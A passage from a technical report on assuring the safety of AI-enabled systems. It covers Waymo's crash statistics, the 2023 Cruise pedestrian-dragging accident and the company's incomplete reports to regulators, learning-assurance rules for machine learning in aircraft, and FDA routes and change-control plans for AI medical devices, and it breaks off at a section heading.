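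Waymo's best answer is its airbag data. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark, and empty seats cannot explain that reduction because airbags open in a hard crash whether or not anyone is sitting in the Waymo.

### Why 271 million miles do not settle the death rate

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, close to the 275 million miles without a death that the 3/p rule requires to show that a car is no more deadly than human drivers. If nobody had died, those 271 million miles would have supported the claim with 94.8% confidence.

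The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The first, which Enrico dates to January 2025, killed one person in San Francisco and involved an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

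The first two should be counted even though Waymo was not to blame, because police data do not allow the benchmark to exclude human drivers who were not to blame for their fatal crashes. With both included, and assuming there were no others, the result depends heavily on the human rate chosen. The national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths in 271 million miles. Cars with that death rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance 43% of the time.

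The IIHS data give a more suitable rate because they come from four of Waymo's five areas, exclude freeways and count vehicles involved in fatal crashes. They show about 2.2 such vehicles per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's mileage. A car no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately.

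Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like Aurora's simulations of fatal crashes, this one cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

The rule also assumes one unchanging system, whereas Waymo adds up the miles of all its releases since 2020. About four fifths of those miles date from 2025 and 2026, which limits the effect of older software on the total. However, Waymo does not publish a crash rate for each release. The company argues that safety researchers often combine versions, and even manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. Combining releases is reasonable for judging Waymo's overall effect on road safety, but not for judging its next release.

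If a software release stayed in use for one month, the fleet would drive about 12 million miles at the average pace since the start of 2025. At Waymo's present rate, it would have about eight injury crashes over that distance, so a release that doubled the rate would probably be noticeable. Serious injuries are much harder to monitor, because even if a release doubled their rate, there would most likely be none that month.

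Finally, Waymo chose the roads, and its comparison covers only surface streets in five areas without appreciable snow. It has driven too few freeway miles to report a result for freeways.

### What the crashes show about the approval process

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the crash data as validating the predictions Waymo makes before release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described a check of whether cars in service meet the figures used to approve them. This would be stage 5 of the scale if outsiders could see the predictions. Waymo publishes the outcomes and the exposure, but not the crash rate it expected of each release.

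The distinction matters even when the outcome is good. If the reviewers expected 0.3 injury crashes per million miles, the actual 0.67 would mean their method underestimates risk by more than half. The car would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but reviewers using the same method might then approve a worse release, or a move to more dangerous roads, based on an overly optimistic forecast.

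Crash types give some indication of where the process works well. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. Front-to-rear crashes showed a much smaller proportional reduction, with 88 compared with 169, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most two-vehicle crashes of this kind in the IIHS study, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. Waymos were hit from behind 13 times and hit the vehicle in front twice. The drivers behind may have been careless, but needless braking by the Waymos, like SMIRK's ghost braking, could also have contributed. IIHS estimates that Waymos were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, but the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

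A harder test of the process would check, for each problem found in service, whether Waymo had foreseen it, how the company noticed it and how long the repair took. Waymo's engineers should have this information. They treat any risk that remains above "very low" as an escalated issue with a deadline, and the field safety team can suspend all or part of the service. Favarò and colleagues write that single events have led Waymo to block a release and to restrict cars already in service, but they do not identify the events or say how often Waymo missed its deadlines.

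According to Teoh and colleagues, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, is examining how a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo had foreseen the general hazard. Its criteria cover pedestrians, and its safety page says its cars regularly handle people suddenly appearing from behind parked cars. The more useful questions are whether the company had tested for children near schools, whether the car slowed down enough for the place, and whether an attentive driver would have hit the child. Waymo's own collision-avoidance tests address the last question, so investigators could compare the company's answer with theirs.

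Waymo's crash comparison omits some safety failures. If a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, there is no crash to report, although the same mistake could kill a child another time. The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched Waymo's car, even if the car helped to cause them, because police records do not count such vehicles either. The approval criteria cover traffic violations and obstructive stops. Publishing the rates of these events per million miles would provide data on precursors to crashes, which the crash record lacks.

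The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. Skilled engineers, costly sensors and a cautious choice of cities might have produced a similar record under a different approval process. Waymo's process is well past stage 3, since the company uses it for a commercial service. The published account of the safety case describes only internal reviewers, so it does not show that the case has reached stage 4. The process meets half of the requirements for stage 5, because an independent institute has examined the outcomes but cannot compare them with Waymo's predictions.

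## The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped with her underneath, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had no one inside. The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The public account of this single accident is unusually detailed, whereas Waymo's record shows how often its cars crash but little about why.

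Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with much of Exponent's text redacted. Both reports exclude Cruise's wider safety processes, so neither examines its assurance framework. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two timelines and draws safety lessons from them. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

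### Two collisions in three seconds

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman started across the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
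|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is travelling at about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends commands to brake and steer. |
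| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software records a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest. |

When it released the reports, Cruise wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent's estimates for human drivers partly support this. A driver surprised at night typically needs two to three seconds to react, then just over a second to brake to a stop from the car's speed. The two collisions were 2.9 seconds apart, so even a quick driver would probably have hit her, though perhaps at a lower speed.

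A computer can react faster than a human driver. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. She had only just landed by then, so the car would have had to respond instantly if it had waited for her to enter its lane. Responding to the Nissan's collision instead would have given it about two seconds to begin braking. Exponent's summary nevertheless says that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

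Up to the first collision, the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Its software checked whether either would cross the car's planned path, but not whether they might hit each other. A pedestrian detector could therefore have met every accuracy target in its safety case without causing the car to slow down.

Koopman also criticises the car's earlier driving. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was still in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would leave it in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other necessary action. Cruise and Quinn Emanuel stress that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan driver, who fled. Koopman accepts this but replies that a driverless car must be able to respond reasonably to other people's mistakes.

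### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose whether the car should stay where it was or pull over, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how serious it seemed. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object as a vulnerable road user. Exponent therefore concluded that the software's failure to keep identifying the person as a pedestrian did not affect its choice.

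The car pulled over because its software misjudged the point of impact. The software inferred that point from where its sensors had last tracked the woman. The front of the car blocked the lidar's view of all but her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A side impact called for pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

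The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. However, its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

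A runtime monitor stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the software classified this as a loss of driving capability. Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel, reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor limited the harm without identifying its cause, and it responded only after the car had been moving for about four seconds.

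Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Great Britain has since proposed the standard of a careful and competent driver. It is debatable whether the car met that standard in the first impact, but it clearly did not when it decided to pull over.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The accident therefore falls mainly under ISO 21448, and a safety case that covered only failures and faults would not have addressed it.

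### What Cruise had assessed beforehand

The public record does not show whether Cruise had listed a person trapped under the car as a hazard. Exponent reviewed the company's justification for where cars could pull over, but the details are redacted in the published report.

Cruise's software was meant to keep the car still after certain collisions, including frontal ones with pedestrians, so its engineers had evidently recognised that moving afterwards could be dangerous. But this protection depended on the software locating the impact correctly. The published documents do not show whether Cruise had tested it with someone lying on the ground, close to the car and largely hidden from the lidar.

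Cruise's published safety argument does not settle the question either. Cruise (2022) described its safety report as transparent and holistic. The passages Exponent reproduces from it define five levels of degraded operation, including one in which the car pulls over and switches on its hazard lights. Those definitions concern malfunctions, whereas the car that pulled over on 2 October had no known fault and did so after a collision. Cruise's December 2022 application to expand its service lists a "process in the event of a collision" among the documents given to regulators, but the covering letter does not describe the process (Cruise, 2022).

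Cruise had good reason to want its cars out of traffic. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) described Cruise cars that had failed in traffic lanes, including some that staff had to retrieve. In December 2022, NHTSA had opened an investigation into hard braking and immobilised Cruise cars, both of which can increase the risk of a crash. Reducing one hazard could make another worse, as with SMIRK's missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

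Engineers call the intended end state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the SAE definition commonly used for automated vehicles requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least dangerous option. A safety case that relies on pulling over therefore has to justify that choice for each type of situation, including when someone may be under the car.

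Koopman argues that a car should not move after such a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over, so even a short wait could have given them a chance to intervene. It is uncertain how well they would have used that chance, because the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening (Fortune, 2024).

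### The incomplete account given to regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, and that day the company briefed several government bodies. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise meant to disclose the dragging by playing a 45-second video and letting it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging in those meetings, although they discussed it fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials.

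California's DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the pull-over and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators, and blamed poor leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. It did not interview the regulators, so this finding rests mainly on the company's documents and its employees' recollections.

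Omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to attribute to a bad connection. Koopman notes that the first two reports to NHTSA, due one and ten days after the accident, did not mention that the vehicle had dragged the pedestrian. A paralegal drafted the first, but messages show that the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved a version without that information.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. For more than three weeks after the accident, its cars had kept running the software that made the wrong decision. A better collision detector would have prevented the dragging, and complete reports would have let regulators consider the danger sooner, so a framework for operating cars needs both reliable engineering and honest reporting.

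In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that an update to the collision detection software would have kept the car still on 2 October. This shows that the update handles the known case, but not how it handles other ways someone might become trapped. The recall did not mention the map error.

In December 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, was threatening Cruise with a $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up (Liedtke, 2023, *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise*). Cruise offered a settlement in January 2024. That month, Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department was also investigating. Cruise's chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

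### What one accident can show about a framework

Before the accident, Cruise had reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Even if both figures were right, they were weak evidence about rare hazards. By the 3/p rule, a million miles without a particular kind of accident supports only the claim that it happens less often than about once every 330,000 miles.

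After reviewing its driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven more than five million miles by the time of the accident, many of them with a human on board. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5% at one per 100 million. The accident therefore fits the more pessimistic end of the estimate better, although one event cannot rule out the other end.

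Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event". If each of the 950 recalled vehicles drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in about three years. A hazard that seems negligible for one car can be likely to occur somewhere in a fleet, which is a good reason to analyse it before expanding the fleet.

Cruise's approval process let through a design that could drag a person, and ordinary testing and millions of miles of driving had not led the company to fix it. The accident does not show which part of the process failed. Engineers may have overlooked the hazard, judged it too unlikely or relied on inadequate tests. An oversight might point to a weak method of hazard analysis, while inadequate tests might mean that people applied a sound method badly. Cruise's hazard analysis and the records of its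 release decisions might distinguish between these explanations.

Cruise also had several features that people often look for in a safety framework. The Robot Report describes a company-wide safety management system and an independent review board with four outside experts. The accident shows that such features are weak evidence that a company has dealt with any particular hazard, though they may have prevented other failures.

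Changes outside Cruise are difficult to attribute to the accident. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) has a section on how its cars behave after a crash, but a Waymo safety report (2020) already had one. ISO 21448 also covered dangers of this kind before the accident. California has since made safety cases compulsory, but the rules that require them also serve several other purposes. The clearest documented effects are Cruise's software repair and Quinn Emanuel's recommendation that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every accident report.

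Cruise's framework reached stage 3 of the scale because the company used it to run a commercial service. Regulators had granted the necessary permits, but the public record does not show that they or the outside board had examined the safety argument for moving after a collision. Cruise calculated its rate for such events only after the accident, so the accident could not test that rate as a prediction.

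## Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation authorities examine an aircraft's software in detail before the aircraft carries passengers. Their method requires that engineers can read a program and explain why each part is there. Nobody can do that with a trained neural network, so regulators and manufacturers have spent several years designing a replacement method.

### How authorities approve conventional airborne software

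Approval begins with the harm that a failure could do. For each function of the aircraft, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and grade the worst credible effect. The grade determines how often the failure may occur and how rigorously developers must work. These are typical figures for large aircraft:

| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | Code that tests must cover |
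|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | Every statement and branch, with proof that each condition in a decision can change the outcome |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Every statement and branch |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set coverage |

The permitted failure rate guides the design of the hardware but not the software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation's software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities. A faulty line of code gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur, so under the standards, developers must find and correct errors rather than estimate how often they will cause a failure.

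A system might be required to warn the crew when a taxiing aircraft comes too close to a closed taxiway. Engineers break this requirement down into rules specific enough to program, such as "if the distance is below 85 metres and the speed is above five knots, sound the alert". Reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers then write tests from the requirements and measure which code the tests execute. A line that never runs may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

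### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Now suppose the system has no map of closed taxiways and must recognise "No Entry" signs in camera images. Engineers can still grade the severity of the harm and write the top-level requirement, but labelled images replace the detailed requirements below it, as they do for a car's pedestrian detector.

Reviewers can trace code to requirements only if the requirements are detailed. They can link the line of code that compares a distance with 85 metres to the requirement that mentions 85 metres, but no single parameter in a neural network represents the shape of a sign.

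Code coverage also becomes meaningless. The code that runs an image network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and every image passes through all of it. One test image can therefore give 100% coverage, even if the network fails to recognise the sign in it.

The program in the aircraft may also differ from the one the developers trained, because moving a network to a smaller on-board computer can change its answers, as with the stop-sign detector.

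SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 gap analysis, explains why developers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI, and was written in preparation for a new one. The problem is less severe when a network only compresses an existing table of answers, as in some designs for collision avoidance, because engineers can compare its output with the table. It is also less severe at Level D, which covers functions whose failure would do little harm, because the standard does not require code coverage there.

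Developers who lose these checks need another reason to trust the network, and the obvious candidate is how rarely it is wrong. Pai expects authorities to require a permitted failure rate for ML components as well as a software level, which would be a departure from past practice. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are not random. But some images turn up more often than others, and Pai defines the network's probability of failure as the combined frequency of all the images it gets wrong:

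P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every image x that the network gets wrong

Like any reliability figure, the result holds only for particular surroundings, so snow on an airport's signs could change it.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement for the broken steps "learning assurance". It developed the idea with Daedalean, a company that makes vision systems for aircraft. Their first joint project, in 2020, used visual landing guidance as its example, and their second used detection of other aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. Daedalean knew the technology well, but it also wanted to sell both kinds of system, so it had an interest in a process they could pass.

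Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with one side going down from requirements to code and the other going up through tests of larger and larger parts. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart explain how EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W. In the first half of the W, a team sets requirements, collects data, and trains and tests a model. In the second half, it installs the model on the aircraft's own equipment and tests it again.

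SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for machine learning (ML) in aircraft. One part of the draft connects the ML component to the aircraft's normal safety assessment, another covers the design of the model, and a third covers its implementation. The ML component includes the software that prepares images for the network and interprets its outputs. DO-178C still applies to the conventional software. The first edition will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples before putting them into use.

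De Cacqueray and colleagues, of Airbus Defence and Space, illustrate the process with a hypothetical system for in-flight refuelling. A network must find the receiving aircraft in images from the tanker's cameras. The safety assessment grades the network's failure as minor and assigns the network to Level D.

At first, the operating domain specifies only F-15 and F-16 aircraft, a clear or cloudy sky, and flight over sea or desert. The team then divides the sky conditions into four kinds of lighting, sunny and cloudy mornings and sunny and cloudy afternoons, and requires each to make up 25% of the images in the main data sets. It also requires 30% of images to show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both, and 10% neither. Real images cannot cover the whole domain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

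Such quotas help check data for completeness, but a dataset can meet them and still lack some combinations of conditions. Images without an F-16 make up 40% of the total, so every image of a cloudy morning could come from that group and both quotas would still be met. The network would then be trained without any images of an F-16 on a cloudy morning. The labels may also be wrong, because the team sorts images by average brightness, and a sunny view over dark sea could be as bright as a cloudy view over pale desert.

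The refuelling team sets aside some images to test how well the model generalises, meaning how well it performs on images it has not seen. It sets aside others to test robustness, for example when the refuelling boom hides part of the receiving aircraft. EASA has also funded research on measuring generalisation and on judging whether data are complete and representative. EASA (2026) calls these topics "central to making AI assurance practicable for aviation", which suggests that they still need work. AMLAS leaves similar questions open.

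### A warning for taxiing aircraft

Pai derives a requirement on a neural network from a safety target, using the example of an aircraft emergency braking system that Dmitriev and colleagues analysed in 2024. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew if they approach a restricted area. The design also includes automatic braking, but Pai considers only the warning.

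The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and must detect a sign from as far as 85 metres away. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres in that time, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to recognise the sign, during which its network examines 12 images.

The safety assessment treats a missing warning as minor because the pilots should be looking for signs anyway. This classification allows one failure per thousand flight hours for the whole warning function. The network's share of this is four failures per 10,000 flights, which the assessment halves because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. The ML component may therefore fail to confirm a sign no more than twice in 10,000 taxi operations.

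The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses a proportion p of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. The result reaches the limit of two in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than 10% of images. At 10%, the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000.

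Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five detections and allowed the network to miss the sign in 19% of images. They used an approximation that Pai considers poorly justified. By Pai's formula, the network would miss about four signs in 10,000 with these values, twice the limit. Pai also corrected their analysis of causes, which had treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, because a network can overlook a sign even when every part of the system works. Specialists made these errors in a small published example, which is a good reason to have a second team check such calculations.

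#### The trouble with independent images

If the network missed 2% of images, the formula predicts that the system would miss about one sign in a billion, the rate permitted for a catastrophic failure. This figure is not credible, because the 12 images show the same sign from almost the same place within about a second. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs.

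Suppose glare makes the network miss one sign in a thousand in all 12 of that sign's images, and the network misses 9.9% of the images of other signs. Its overall miss rate is 10%, as required, but the system misses at least ten signs in 10,000, which is five times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. In Pai's view, engineers may assume independence to set the requirement but not to verify that the network meets it, so they must test the component on realistic image sequences. This defence is reasonable only if the tests count missed signs as well as missed images, because a network that passes the image test alone could still be far too dangerous.

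Pai also calculates how many test images would be enough to estimate the network's miss rate. For a margin of error ε and a chance δ that the true rate lies outside it, the number is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With a margin of 1.2 percentage points and a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it, the network needs 26,393 images. These must represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate and be independent of each other, so taking 12 images from each of 2,200 filmed approaches would not meet the requirement.

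By the 3/p rule, testing the limit on missed signs directly would take about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss. At two signs per flight and four hours per flight, that is 7,500 flights or 30,000 flight hours. Ten aircraft flying eight hours a day would need about a year, if their flights covered a realistic mix of airports and weather. Field experience can therefore test a safety target for a minor function, but testing a one-in-a-billion target would take far more flying than is practical.

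#### What the study leaves unproved

Pai tested no network, so the study shows how to derive a requirement but not whether any detector can meet it. It also assumes that the camera works, that the images reach the system intact and that no other object resembles a "No Entry" sign. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave them out. Lowering the threshold from six detections would catch more signs but cause more false alarms, much like the trade-off that SMIRK's developers faced.

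The minor grade depends on the pilots staying attentive. After years of reliable warnings, a crew might look for signs less carefully, and a missed warning would then matter more. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If the system could also brake by itself, the assessment would have to cover unnecessary emergency stops. This might lead to a higher grade, which would require a much lower failure rate.

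The braking study is a worked illustration, at stage 1 of the scale, and so is the refuelling example.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

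These specifications are general, and EASA plans a second proposal to adapt them to particular areas of aviation. Until that proposal is complete, a manufacturer cannot know exactly how the specifications will apply to its kind of aircraft. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the first proposal as the first step of the rulemaking task. De Cacqueray and colleagues report that EASA planned to begin with "soft law".

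EASA's technical guidance has moved ahead of its rules. It divides uses of AI into levels by the human user's role. The taxi warning would probably count as Level 1, in which AI assists a person. At Level 2, AI can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The March 2024 guidance covered Levels 1 and 2. A proposed new issue, published on 3 June 2026, added Level 3 and reinforcement learning, although no final rules yet exist for the simpler uses.

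The joint standard is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee had been working since 2019 and had so far published a statement of concerns and a list of terms.

In the United States, the FAA published a 140-page report in 2022 on its joint research with Daedalean into neural networks that guide small aircraft to a runway. Daedalean says the FAA and EASA each issued a formal paper on its technology in April 2022, but it listed certification of a product as a future step. The FAA has since held technical meetings on AI safety assurance. At one in November 2024, Dmitriev and Pai presented a joint project between the FAA and the committee writing the new standard.

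### No approved function found

A May 2021 press release in AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* said that Daedalean and EASA's two joint projects had made it possible to certify the first ML applications that assist a pilot. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois later named runway overrun warnings as a likely first use, followed by traffic detection. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

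EASA certified a runway-overrun warning for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes an "energy-based" system that calculates landing performance during the approach and after touchdown. Conventional software can do that, and the article does not mention machine learning, so the certification is not evidence that EASA has approved a machine-learning function.

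Two web searches on 4 December 2026 found no report that any authority had approved a safety-significant ML function for a civil aircraft. One may exist, since approval of a minor function on a small aeroplane could get little publicity. Without a confirmed approval, this section cannot report a criticality level or flight hours in service.

Learning assurance has reached stage 2 of the scale. Daedalean has tested its landing guidance in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet, and EASA has worked on several certification projects, but none has produced a confirmed approval. Soudain said the traffic detector would undergo continuous safety assessment once in service. This assessment could supply the first useful field data if the assessors can count the aircraft the detector misses as well as those it finds.

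## AI-enabled medical devices after approval

Hospitals have used officially authorised AI for years, whereas no machine-learning function in a civil aircraft has a confirmed approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices that goes back to 1995. As of its 4 September 2026 update, the list had 1,614 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. They include software that picks out urgent CT scans and software that looks for irregular heartbeats.

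The count is approximate because the FDA compiles the list from AI terms in a device's documents and from its classification, and may miss a product whose maker uses other terms. The agency plans to look for ways to mark devices that contain large language models.

### Three routes to market

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain et al., 2025) describes three routes to the American market and counts how many of 691 AI devices had taken each by July 2023.

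| Route | Intended for | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device, called the predicate | 668 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | That the device itself is safe and effective | 20 |
| Premarket approval | Devices that could cause substantial injury or illness | Safety and effectiveness, under the strictest review | 3 |

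The 510(k) route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. The predicate may not have had a rigorous trial either, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next. For example, if reviewers accept any cancer detector that finds at most two percentage points fewer cancers than its predicate, and the first detector finds 90% of cancers, the fifth one after it could find only 80%, although every comparison was acceptable. About a third of the AI devices cleared by this route descend from devices without AI, whose track records give a reviewer little information about how a learned model fails.

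Lin and colleagues searched 691 public FDA summaries for evidence. Just over half gave a study design, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Three summaries reported patient outcomes, such as survival. Among the summaries that gave a study size, the median was 300. By the 3/p rule, 300 patients without a serious error would support only the claim that such errors affect fewer than one patient in 100.

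A company may have given the FDA studies that the public summary leaves out, so a device may have been tested even if its summary reports no evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found clinical performance studies for about half the devices it examined. For another quarter, however, the documents explicitly stated that no such studies had been done. Fewer than a third of the studies it found gave separate data for men and women.

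### Agreeing on updates in advance

Many devices change after authorisation. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. A predetermined change control plan lets a company agree certain future changes with the FDA in advance, so it does not have to submit a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

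According to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the company's method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that companies can use such plans on all three routes, and that the guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission.

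Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected brain bleeds on CT scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on scans from more hospitals. The acceptance test uses 400 scans with a bleed, none of which were used to train the original or the retrained model. The retrained model passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity, the share of bleeds found, is no worse than a loss of two percentage points.

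The old version finds 360 of the 400 bleeds and the new one finds 368. It catches 16 that the old version missed and misses eight that the old version caught. Sensitivity rises by two percentage points (confidence interval −0.4 to 4.4), so the update passes. The plan would also need a limit on false alarms, which tend to rise with sensitivity.

The update could still harm some patients. Suppose 40 of the bleeds were on scans from portable machines, and the old version found 36 of these while the new one finds 30. The overall result is unchanged, but the model now misses a quarter of the bleeds on portable scans instead of a tenth. A good plan would set a limit for each important group, and the company would need far more than 40 portable scans to show that any loss was within two points. The plan does not mention other diseases, so the company could not use it to add a stroke detector.

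If the new version passes the test, the company has some grounds for applying the old version's operating record to it. But because the test uses stored scans, it cannot show whether radiologists will respond differently to the new version's alerts, so the company still has to monitor the new version in hospitals.

### Recalls and clinical evidence

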